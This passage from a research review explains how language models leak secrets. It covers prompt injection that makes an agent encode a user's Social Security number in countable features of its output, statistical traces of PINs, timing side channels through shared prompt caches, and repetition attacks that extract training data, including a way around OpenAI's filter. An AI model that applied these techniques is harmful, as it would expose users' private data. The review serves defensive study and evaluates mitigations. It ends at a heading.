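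The attack used about 20 lists per PIN. It recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly and ranked 36 among its top five guesses out of 10,000 candidates. The researchers had removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it by one digit, so the trace didn't depend on exact or near copies of the PIN. The attack was much weaker on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other.

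In a simpler test, the attacker had to decide from one list which of four PINs the prompt contained, or whether it contained none. With the ordinary secrecy instruction, the attacker was right 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 60.0 percent when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, and to 44.0 percent when the prompt warned of an audit for leaks.

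The two studies tested different instructions, models and attacks. The long policy in the first told models to guard a value, while the instructions in the second mostly addressed the value's influence on the lists, where the leak occurred. Neither result is a good reason to prefer a casual instruction, which might make a model more likely to state the secret outright.

Telling a model to keep a word secret can stop the word from appearing in its writing but also lead it to hint at the word. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but many drew on it. One model with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument with a bow. A second copy of the model then had to match a secret word to one of two stories. Opus 4.6 chose the right story 78 percent of the time.

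When Opus was told to avoid every theme connected with the word, the observer's accuracy fell to 25 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. An observer who reversed each answer would have been right 75 percent of the time. Opus had avoided the secret word's themes so thoroughly that the other story looked like the better match. But the stricter instruction made the exact word much harder to name. Across seven models, correct guesses fell from 45 to 2 in 210 trials.

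### Detecting a memory the answer never mentions

Fairoze and colleagues next tested facts in natural language, using an invented person and writing tasks from CIMemories. They gave Opus 4.6 random sets of 15 saved memories and trained a small model to judge from Opus's messages whether a particular memory had been in the context. For comparison, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to look for memories that the messages actually repeated.

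They measured advantage, the share of present memories detected minus the share of absent memories wrongly reported as present. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The trained model scored 0.319 and DeepSeek-R1 0.058.

In one example, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in someone's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, which both methods detected. The person's memories also included two books about adoption, which the email didn't mention and only the trained model detected.

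With an advantage of 0.319, the trained model is still far from reliable. It detected 63.8 percent of present memories but also reported 31.9 percent of absent ones. If half of the possible memories are present, about two-thirds of its positive findings are right. If it is used to detect a condition that only 1 person in 100 has, about 2 percent of its positive findings are right. At the DeepSeek judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, the trained model detected 14.0 percent of present memories, compared with 8.2 percent for DeepSeek. The experiment covered one invented person and 15 facts.

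### Planted text in contexts of up to 256,000 tokens

For the active attack, the researchers built an agent with the kind of files that OpenClaw uses. They put a random Social Security number near the top of a file about the user and filled the rest with invented journal entries, financial records, health notes and other memories until the context reached the desired size. They tested ten numbers at each of seven context sizes, with both Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

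The attacker planted text that made the model encode digits in a countable feature of its output. The attacker started by trying to obtain the first digit and, if that worked, tried to obtain the other eight.

| Context size, tokens | Claude, leading digit | Claude, other eight | Gemini, leading digit | Gemini, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added memories | 10/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 2/3 |
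| 1,000 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| 4,000 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| 16,000 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 9/10 | 2/9 |
| 64,000 | 10/10 | 4/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| 128,000 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 |
| 256,000 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |

Overall, the attack obtained all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that longer contexts weakened the second stage for Claude and strengthened it for Gemini. Ten trials per size are too few to compare individual rows, so the next table combines the rows. Its ranges are 95 percent Wilson confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts.

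| Second stage | 16,000 tokens or fewer | 64,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35/38 = 92% (79 to 97%) | 17/30 = 57% (39 to 73%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13/32 = 41% (26 to 58%) | 16/30 = 53% (36 to 70%) |

Claude's decline of 35 percentage points (confidence interval about 15 to 54) would be unlikely by chance. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.001 for a difference this large if length had no effect. Gemini's change could be noise, since its interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 35. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, but the experiment reused the same ten numbers, so the true uncertainty is harder to judge.

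Despite its decline, Claude could still find the number. During the attack, it also wrote the whole number in plain text in 69 of 70 trials, because it reasoned about the digits before encoding them. It did so in all 40 trials at 16,000 tokens or fewer and in 29 of the 30 longer ones. Claude therefore got worse at encoding the remaining digits correctly, and any attention dilution wasn't enough to hide the number from it. If the attacker received the plain text as well, context length made almost no difference to what leaked. Gemini never wrote the number in plain text.

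In a separate control without planted text, the researchers simply asked for the number. They asked five times for each number and context size, or 350 times per model, and neither model disclosed any part of it at any length. About 150 of the requests to each model were at 64,000 tokens or more, so the true success rate at those lengths is probably below 2 percent. This is good evidence that length alone didn't make the models comply with plain requests, though a more persistent attacker might have succeeded.

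The design doesn't separate total length from distance, because the number was always near the top of the file. The added memories were also realistic personal records, so they changed the context's content as well as its length.

The passive leakage experiments used short prompts, so the long-context results don't cover passive leakage. The closest evidence is a test in which the researchers moved a two-digit secret from an explicit instruction into a file of personal notes and surrounded it with a biography containing other numbers. Recovery fell from 38 to 3 percent for Opus and from 49 to 1 percent for GPT-5.4, but it stayed at 54 percent or above for Gemini. Holtzman and West similarly suggest that a longer, richer prompt might mask a secret under other influences, but they didn't test this. For some models, a long context could therefore weaken the statistical trace of the number while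 leaving it fully available to an attacker who plants text.

### What an attacker has to know

The passive attack on numbers works only if the attacker knows which model the victim uses and how many digits the secret has, because each decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The prompt must also single out a protected value, since a general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid. The test of different instructions showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the prompt's exact wording.

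Training a decoder requires many queries to the public model. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that, at August 2026 prices, this costs $7.26 for two-digit secrets on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $4,994 for the adaptive attack against Opus with four-digit secrets, which took 200,000 training queries. The attacker can then reuse the decoder against anyone who uses the same model. The victim sees none of the training traffic, but the model's provider does and could look for this pattern of queries.

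The experiments used only random numbers. Real PINs are often dates, and older Social Security numbers reflect where they were issued, and these patterns could make them easier or harder to recover. Passwords and free text have no short list of possible values, and the researchers didn't try to reconstruct them. Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the tests, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on them.

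### Why filters and refusals may not be enough

El Yadini recommended output filtering for the customer-service assistant, but Fairoze and colleagues argue that neither refusals nor filters can fully protect a secret in the context window. A refusal controls what the model states, but the secret can still influence its other answers. A filter that looks for the secret or a paraphrase of it won't catch a list of random numbers that leaks the secret by omitting it. If a filter blocks one encoding, an active attacker can search for another that gets through.

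The argument is strongest for passive leakage, because the decoders worked on text with all its digits removed, which no filter for disclosed numbers would have caught. The evidence for the active attack is weaker. A search for the user's own Social Security number across all the text the model produced would have flagged 69 of Claude's 70 trials, but none of Gemini's. The researchers didn't measure how well their attacks would work against deployed defences.

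A filter can also look for signs of an attack instead of the secret. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LeakGauge, which checks before the model starts writing whether its internal state favours a description of leaking behaviour. On attacks it had not encountered, LeakGauge's AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.996 across 11 models. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless request. LeakGauge might catch planted instructions like those in the Social Security experiment, but that remains untested. A plain request for random numbers may contain nothing suspicious for it to detect.

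### Making the output independent of the secret

A complete defence against statistical traces would make the model's output equally likely whatever the secret is. Differential privacy is a mathematical way of approaching this. A randomised process M satisfies it if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ only in the protected information, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

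The number ε limits how much the protected information can change the probability of any output, and δ allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. If both are zero, the output reveals nothing about the information. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the information as without it.

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, apply this to text in a model's context. The operator first labels the sensitive tokens. For each token of the answer, the system runs the model once with the sensitive tokens and once with placeholders instead, which produces two sets of probabilities. It then mixes them:

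p = λ × p(with the secret) + (1 − λ) × p(without it)

The system chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the probabilities without the secret. Suppose the probability that the next digit is 7 is 10 percent without the secret and 1 percent with it. An observer could exploit that tenfold difference. With λ = 0.2, the probability becomes 8.2 percent, and the difference shrinks to about 1.2-fold.

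Small differences still accumulate over a long answer. If each token can shift the odds by 2 percent, 100 tokens can shift them by a factor of about 7 in the worst case. The guarantee therefore weakens as the answer gets longer, unless the limit per token is stricter. It also covers only the tokens that the operator has labelled, so an account number the operator missed gets no protection. Nearby text may also reveal a labelled number.

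The amount of computation DP-Fusion needs depends on how many groups of sensitive information require separate limits. One group requires two runs of the model per token, and five groups require six, though these can run at the same time. Some other methods need much more computation. *InvisibleInk* (2025) reports that an earlier approach needed at least 100 times the computation of ordinary generation to produce usable text.

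A less demanding approach is to add random noise only where the trace is likely to appear. Bhardwaj and colleagues added it to the scores of 22 numeric tokens in Qwen3-8B. The attack recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise and none with strong noise. But the trials with noise also used a less precise version of the model, so the noise may not explain the whole drop. This kind of noise doesn't guarantee protection, and it wouldn't hide traces in an answer's wording or length.

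A method with a formal guarantee still needs testing, because the software may not match the mathematics. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) insert recognisable markers into example text, ask questions designed to extract them, and compare the leakage with the guaranteed limit. Fairoze and colleagues point out that this audit counts a refusal as successful protection, so it wouldn't detect passive leakage.

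*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies differential privacy to contexts of up to a million tokens to hide the text from the model provider. It adds noise to the text on the user's own computer before sending it, and software on that computer then restores the original words in the answer. The method doesn't control what the finished answer reveals to whoever reads it.

None of these methods suits a task that requires the secret. An agent filling in a tax form has to produce the correct Social Security number, so its output must depend on that number. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of any context used to generate text for outsiders. For the tax form, the model could write a placeholder, and ordinary software could insert the number after checking where the form is going.

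## Prompt caches shared between users

A prompt cache can leak information through the speed of an answer instead of its content. This happens when a service saves computation by reusing work done for one customer to answer another. Refusals and output filters can't stop the leak, because the model doesn't have to disclose anything, follow a planted instruction or write more than one token.

### What the cache holds and why providers keep it

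Before a model can start its answer, it has to compute keys and values for every input token in every layer, a stage called prefill. It stores them in the KV cache, whose size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. A key-value head is one set of keys and values, which several attention heads may share to save memory. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 327,680 bytes (about 0.33 MB) per token. An input of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 GB, although its text is only about half a megabyte. A million tokens need about 328 GB, more than four 80 GB chips can hold.

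Each new request in a conversation begins by repeating the earlier text. Instead of discarding the keys and values for that text after each answer, prompt caching keeps them so the model doesn't have to compute them again.

The savings are largest for long prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Fable 5.2 of $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. Sending the same 100,000-token opening 20 times would cost $16 without caching and $1.38 with it, provided each request starts within five minutes of the last. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80 percent. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) credits caching with making long-running agents feasible.

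### How a shorter wait reveals another customer's text

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening have the same keys and values up to the point where they differ. If the first word differs, none of the keys and values after it can be reused.

Serving software splits prompts into blocks, which are 16 tokens long in the widely used program vLLM. It labels each block with a code calculated from the block's text and the previous block's label. A new request can reuse stored blocks up to the first label that doesn't match. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that these labels depend only on the text, so one customer's request can match another's unless the operator adds something to separate them.

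Suppose a law firm sends a confidential contract to a model, and a few minutes later a rival with a copy sends it to the same service. The rival's answer starts unusually soon because the service has already processed the text. The rival learns that somebody recently submitted the contract, but not who submitted it or what they asked.

The time saved is roughly the number of reused tokens divided by the number the server can process per second. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that reusing 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds on a server running a small Llama model, which implies about 15,000 tokens per second. At that speed, reusing an opening of 100 tokens saves about 7 milliseconds, while reusing one of 10,000 saves about two-thirds of a second. Normal variation in response times can easily hide the smaller saving but not the larger one.

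Sun and Xiao's measurements under realistic traffic also show that longer texts leak more, regardless of content. With the server at a quarter to half of its capacity, detection based on the time to the first token had an advantage (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) of −0.03 to 0.19 for a 1,024-token text and 0.79 to 0.97 for a 4,096-token text.

Length also determines whether a prompt enters the cache. Anthropic's latest models require at least 512 tokens, and OpenAI's recent models require 1,024. System prompts can now be tens of thousands of tokens long, so many requests reach the minimum before the user's text begins.

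A longer opening is less useful to an attacker trying to discover unknown text. To find the next word, the attacker has to tell a right guess from a wrong one, and those two requests differ by at most one cached block, however long the opening is.

### An audit of 17 providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford team's tests of commercial services for shared caches in September and October 2024. The team compared two sets of response times. For the first, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters. For the second, an account sent entirely new letters. Random text made it almost impossible for a stranger's prompt to match by accident.

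The researchers collected 250 times for each set and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = the largest value, over all times t, of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)

F(t) is the share of answers that arrived within time t. If 80 percent of answers in the first set arrived within half a second, but only 20 percent in the second did, D would be at least 0.6. Without caching, both sets should follow the same distribution and D should be small. The researchers reported caching only if the probability of getting such a large D by chance was below 1 in 100 million, and they used a stricter limit when they ran several tests.

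The tests detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only among users in the same organisation, as their documentation stated.

The test could miss a cache. DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens it had read from its cache, but the researchers found no difference in its response times. They used the reported counts to confirm that DeepSeek kept users' caches separate.

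After the team notified the providers in October 2024, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

The researchers couldn't turn this signal into a practical way to recover unknown prompts. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token would have ruined every later guess. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because an attacker's own guess enters the cache and can make the next attempt look like a match. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) had recovered prompts in a simulation, but Gu and colleagues note that the simulation had no network delays and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

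### Recovering whole prompts on one server

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the order of a server's answers instead of measuring tiny delays. They attacked SGLang, a serving program that by default gave priority to the waiting requests whose openings matched the most cached text. A correct guess at the next token of another user's prompt matched one more cached token than a wrong guess, so the server answered it sooner. The attacker used a language model to suggest likely tokens and repeated the process token by token.

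The experiment gave the attacker favourable conditions. One server ran Llama2-13B on one 80 GB chip. The attacker knew the server's scheduling rules, used the same model to generate guesses and could send as many requests as needed. In the cost test, only one other user was sending prompts. The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt in advance.

| Kind of prompt | Number tested | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Average guesses per prompt |
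|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms with blanks to fill in | 180 | 56 | 102 | 4,843 |
| Descriptions of a role for the model | 153 | 120 | 33 | 1,502 |
| Instructions | 1,000 | 899 | 101 | 2,183 |

Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95 percent for these tests, but they count partial recovery as success. The attacker recovered only 31 percent of the forms in full. The success rate rose to 98 percent when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the surrounding template, and to 99 percent when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input.

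Knowing the template also greatly reduced the number of requests the attack needed. For one fitness form, 60 requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. The published counts leave out filler requests the attack also requires, so the real totals are higher.

A long secret is harder to recover in full because the attacker has to finish before the server deletes it from the cache to make room for other requests. In a separate test, the average recovered length fell sharply once the server had more than 200 simulated users. The researchers did not try the attack on a public cloud, where a guess might go to a different machine from the one holding the victim's text.

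### The main providers' rules in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI state that different organisations never share caches. Anthropic also keeps separate caches for each workspace within an organisation on its own platform, but not on Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed service on Google Cloud. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default or an hour for a higher price, and each use renews them.

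OpenAI keeps cache entries for its recent models for at least 30 minutes by default and up to 24 hours. The longer an entry lasts, the more time someone has to test for it. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* lists a default of 24 hours for newer models on Azure.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI tell customers how many tokens each request read from the cache. Anyone who shares a cache can therefore detect a match without measuring response times. An application that serves many people through one OpenAI account can give each person a separate cache key, which OpenAI recommends partly to prevent "cache-hit probing" between users.

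### When a reseller puts its customers in one cache

Limiting a cache to one organisation does not protect people from each other if they reach the provider through the same organisation's account. People often share an account this way when they use a relay, a company that forwards its customers' requests to many model providers. OpenRouter, the largest relay studied here, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month.

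*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks shared prompt caches between accounts in November and December 2025. Fahey found no sign of sharing when two accounts connected directly to each provider. When the accounts connected through OpenRouter's default service, all three providers showed some sharing. Groq reported cached text for every test request from the second account, and OpenAI did so for 4.8 percent. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply when invited to view it.

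The problem persisted in broader tests. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that one OpenRouter account could detect another's text through 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7 percent of the volume. It also examined five open-source relay programs. None gave customers separate provider credentials by default, and when customers shared credentials, all five programs let one customer detect another's text at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

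On one live route, the team recovered eight consecutive pieces of an unknown text, 16 bits of information in total, which is equivalent to choosing correctly among four options eight times. The researchers had created the text and controlled both accounts. Other tests ran into limits on precision, routing and the number of requests. Step-by-step recovery can therefore work on a real service under suitable conditions, but this result is far from copying a stranger's long document. Gu's team and Fahey also used their own random text, so none of these live tests measured how often attackers steal customers' prompts.

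A relay may not be able to give every customer a separate account. Anthropic, for example, allows up to 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers can't give each one its own. It needs another label, derived from the customer's identity, that the provider uses both when storing text and when looking it up.

### The price of closing the leak

Separate caches remove the signal because another customer's text can never produce a match. The loss of efficiency depends on how much text customers have in common. Gu and colleagues expect caches for individual users to keep many of the benefits, since different people seldom begin their prompts with the same long text. But thousands of users of one application may share its system prompt and tool definitions. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gain in its tests.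 In *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), isolation lengthened the median wait for the first token by about 45 percent on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and by several times on smaller models as load increased.

Delaying cached answers to match uncached ones seems to offer a compromise. The customer loses the faster reply, but the provider still saves computing time. Mirage adds the delay only after a prompt opening has been followed by an unusual number of different continuations, and it reduced the success of three published attacks to near chance. It is designed to stop attackers from recovering unknown text and deliberately doesn't delay the first few requests, so it isn't meant to stop someone from checking once whether a document they already have is cached.

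Sun and Xiao found that delaying the answer to a matching request can fail to hide the match. When a server skips work for one request, it can start the requests behind it sooner, and an attacker can detect the match from those other requests. In tests that replayed real traffic at up to half of the server's capacity, one check detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. If only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, however, the researchers can guarantee only that at least 14 percent of positive results are right.

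The method can also help reveal which documents a retrieval-augmented generation system has retrieved. In a test, an attacker who knew when a user asked a question had to identify which of four document chunks the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97 percent of the time on an idle server and 85 percent at half capacity, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Adding random delays to every answer as a defence would slow the service considerably. On an idle server, reducing the advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved. Sun and Xiao also proved that, under any such defence, an attacker can use any benefit that customers notice from other people's cached text as a signal. Preventing all leakage therefore means that only the provider can benefit from the savings.

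Sharing only public text avoids much of this conflict. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a system that shares cache entries it classifies as harmless and keeps the rest private. The system processed up to 2.66 times as many requests as systems with stricter isolation. However, its protection depends on recognising private text, so any private passage it misses remains exposed.

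A relay that knows where the public instructions end can let customers share a cache up to that point and separate the rest, without judging the content. Sun, Cai and colleagues modelled this arrangement with 5,713 recorded request events. Customers shared cached public system instructions and tool definitions, and everything after them was cached separately. Most of the reuse remained, and costs rose by only 1.7 to 2.5 percent. A match on the shared part can still reveal that someone is using those instructions, so an operator with a confidential system prompt would have to cache that separately too.

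## Long runs of repeated words and the release of training text

Language models can also leak text memorised in training. In 2023 researchers found that a very repetitive conversation could cause this. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly, it repeated the word several hundred times, then began writing unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was an exact copy of material from the web.

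### What the 2023 attack recovered

For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 querying GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of its training text. The revised version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same money, or less than a cent each. The longest passage had over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9 percent contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

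OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers merged four public training collections into nine terabytes of text and searched it for ChatGPT's output. A passage counted as a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. They chose that number by comparing the collections with news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe. In a sample of 494 outputs, a manual web search found copied text in 150, but their method found it in only 70.

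Repetition raised ChatGPT's rate of copied output about 150-fold. ChatGPT had looked safe in earlier tests. When the team prompted it with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02 percent of its output belonged to a copied passage, compared with 0.85 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the chat training.

A further test showed that the chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the chat model and the Instruct model all but the last 50 tokens of each. The chat model completed 3.5 percent of the passages exactly, and the Instruct model completed 75 percent.

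### How OpenAI responded

The researchers noticed the fault on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28. By then OpenAI had begun rejecting inputs with long runs of a single token. ChatGPT also began flagging requests for endless repetition as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

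Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, report that their security team at Dropbox got past the filter by repeating a two-token phrase. GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of a software manual after 2,048 repeats, and GPT-4 produced a close match to a published translation of Genesis after 12,000. The four matching stretches of the manual were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none would meet the 50-token rule, though two are well above the longest chance overlap that Nasr's team had found. OpenAI confirmed both findings as extraction of training data and was blocking repeated phrases by January 29, 2024, five days after the report.

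Nasr's team found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a multi-token word never made it release training text. The Dropbox team's result is compatible with this, because they put the repeats in the input instead of asking the model to write them. When Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase, it did so for more than 10,700 tokens, until the connection timed out.

The original team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, argues that such a filter blocks one exploit but leaves the vulnerability in place. The model still holds the memorised text, and some other input may cause the model to release it.

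### Whether newer models still do it

The 2025 version of the study also covers Gemini 1.5 Pro, which released 23 passages for $113, or about $5 each. That is more than 600 times the cost per passage for ChatGPT.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar test with 3,750 prompts, which used 125 different single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models stopped repeating the character about 59 percent of the time. Roughly 0.2 percent of what followed matched the training data, and the matches were often standard code or web text. If that figure is a share of outputs, only four or five outputs in the whole test matched. Google could check against its real training data, so this result avoids the undercounting in the ChatGPT study.

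Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, found much the same in open models. They gave 500 repetition prompts to Llama 2 70B, a model without chat training. It stopped repeating in 78 percent of cases but produced a verbatim passage of training text for only one prompt (0.2 percent). Three chat-trained Llama models produced none. With 500 prompts per model, the test could have missed a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

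In 2025, repetition still disrupted models' output more often than not, but it had become a poor way to obtain training text. These tests predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, whose rates could differ if their chat training or memorisation has changed.

### How a model recognises the first token

An attention head has to distribute all of its attention even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Models learn to put the surplus on an attention sink, usually the first token, whose value adds little to the result. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced how this sink forms and why repetition disrupts it, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as their main example.

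The process starts in the first attention layer, where heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the one they are processing. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. Its output contains its own value alone, while the output for a later token is a blend of several values. This difference marks the first token clearly enough for a single neuron to tell first tokens from all others. (A neuron here is a small unit that responds to one pattern in a token's vector.)

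One layer later, two other neurons respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the token's vector. Later layers then attend heavily to the enlarged vector.

In a long run of one word, every token has the same value, so attention averages them to that same value. The first layer's output for a token late in the run is therefore nearly what it would be if the token stood alone. The neurons amplify this output as they would for a real first token, and later layers attend heavily to the repeated token. The model then stops following the text normally.

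### Why the opening loses its influence

Yona and colleagues also proved that this confusion must eventually occur. Their proof covers inputs made of k opening tokens, such as an instruction, followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches the one it would have if that token were the entire input.

The proof for one layer is short. Let v be the value of the repeated token, v₁ to vₖ the values of the opening tokens, and a₁ to aₖ the shares of attention that the last copy gives them. The copies receive all the remaining attention, and they all carry v. The attention output therefore differs from v by

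(a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ) − (a₁ + … + aₖ)v

Veličković and colleagues' limit on attention says that no share can exceed exp(δ)/n, where δ is the largest gap between scores. If no value vector is longer than r, the difference is at most

2rk × exp(δ) / n

which shrinks to zero as n grows. The opening fades through attention dilution, and because the tokens that replace it are identical, nothing else takes over its role. The remaining operations in a layer can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so the result extends to any fixed number of layers. It holds for any position encoding that affects only queries and keys and stays within fixed limits, which includes the common rotary kind.

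The formula gives no useful estimate of how many repeats a real model needs. With an opening of five tokens and a δ of 5.8, roughly the average for the two small Gemma models, the limit on the difference after 500 repeats is 6.6r, but two vectors of length r can never differ by more than 2r. Real models converge much sooner. In Llama 2, the first layer's output for each of four words came close to its output for the word alone within 500 repeats, despite a short opening.

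The Dropbox team had seen a similar effect in October 2023, when it placed 16,000 copies of a word between two questions and GPT-3.5 ignored the first question. A model could presumably ignore a confidentiality rule at the start of a system prompt in the same way.

### Evidence from inside the models

Yona and colleagues measured the size of each token's vector in the early layers. As a word repeated, its vectors grew until they were about as large as the vector of the special marker that opens an input. When they set the output of the suspected neurons to zero, the vectors of both the marker and the repeated words shrank, so the same neurons must be enlarging both.

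They found such neurons in four models, although the number of repeats needed to create a false sink varied almost ninefold.

| Model | Repeats needed | Neurons responsible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

The account is incomplete. Some words never created a sink in Llama 2, no matter how many times they were repeated. The first-layer behaviour was also specific to Llama 2, so the other models must mark their first tokens somewhat differently.

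### A test of what creates the mark

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (September 2026), Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested three possible reasons why first tokens become sinks: the special opening marker, the rotary position encoding (RoPE), and the fact that a first token can attend only to itself. They scored each token by the share of attention heads whose average attention to it exceeded 30 percent.

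The opening marker attracted attention wherever it was placed, but an ordinary word in first place also became a sink. Giving the first token a false position made little difference, lowering its score by less than 2.5 points in each of five models. Forcing the sixteenth token of an ordinary text to attend only to itself had a large effect in most of the models.

| Model | Sixteenth token's score, normally | When it attends only to itself |
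|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Doing this in only three early layers produced at least 90 percent of the effect. These results support the first step of Yona's account through a direct intervention and in more models, though the evidence from Mistral is weak.

When an input consisted entirely of one repeated word, Llama 3.2 enlarged the vectors at every position, as Yona's account predicts, but attention spread across the run instead of settling on one token. The first token scored zero in all five models. This is partly arithmetic, because 64 equally attractive tokens can't each receive more than 30 percent of the attention. Still, the result suggests that a long run doesn't simply add a second sink. It may make hundreds of tokens candidates for a role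 that one token normally fills. Kiya and colleagues didn't test whether the models then wrote unrelated text.

A single different word at the start of the run was enough to keep the later vectors at normal size. This is compatible with Yona's experiments, where the run followed an opening, because those runs were much longer. Kiya's team measured vector sizes in runs of 64 tokens (128 for Llama 2), while the smallest number of repeats in Yona's table is 450. In a short run, the different word still contributes enough to the blend to prevent the mark.

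### Similar words, and a patch

Exact repetition isn't needed to produce the unusually large vectors. In Llama 2, individual heads in the first layer handle their own groups of tokens. Yona and colleagues found that different tokens from the same group could together trigger the effect, because the head treats them alike. Even two such tokens were enough to enlarge the vectors of both. A filter that looks for repeated words would miss this input. The researchers didn't measure how often such input leads to the release of training text.

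The proposed fix changes the model instead of filtering its input. While the model reads a prompt, the patch measures how strongly the enlarging neuron responds to the second token, which is not a sink in normal text. It then sets the neuron's response to that same value for every later token in the prompt and the answer. The real first token keeps its large vector, and no other token can acquire one.

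The patch had small side effects on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Score changes for LLaMA-1 and Llama 2 ranged from −1.83 to +0.97 points, with no clear direction. Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The evidence that the patch keeps models repeating the word consists of sample outputs, so its success rate is unknown. Whoever applies the patch needs access to the weights and has to find the right neurons in each model.

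### Why the new text is sometimes memorised

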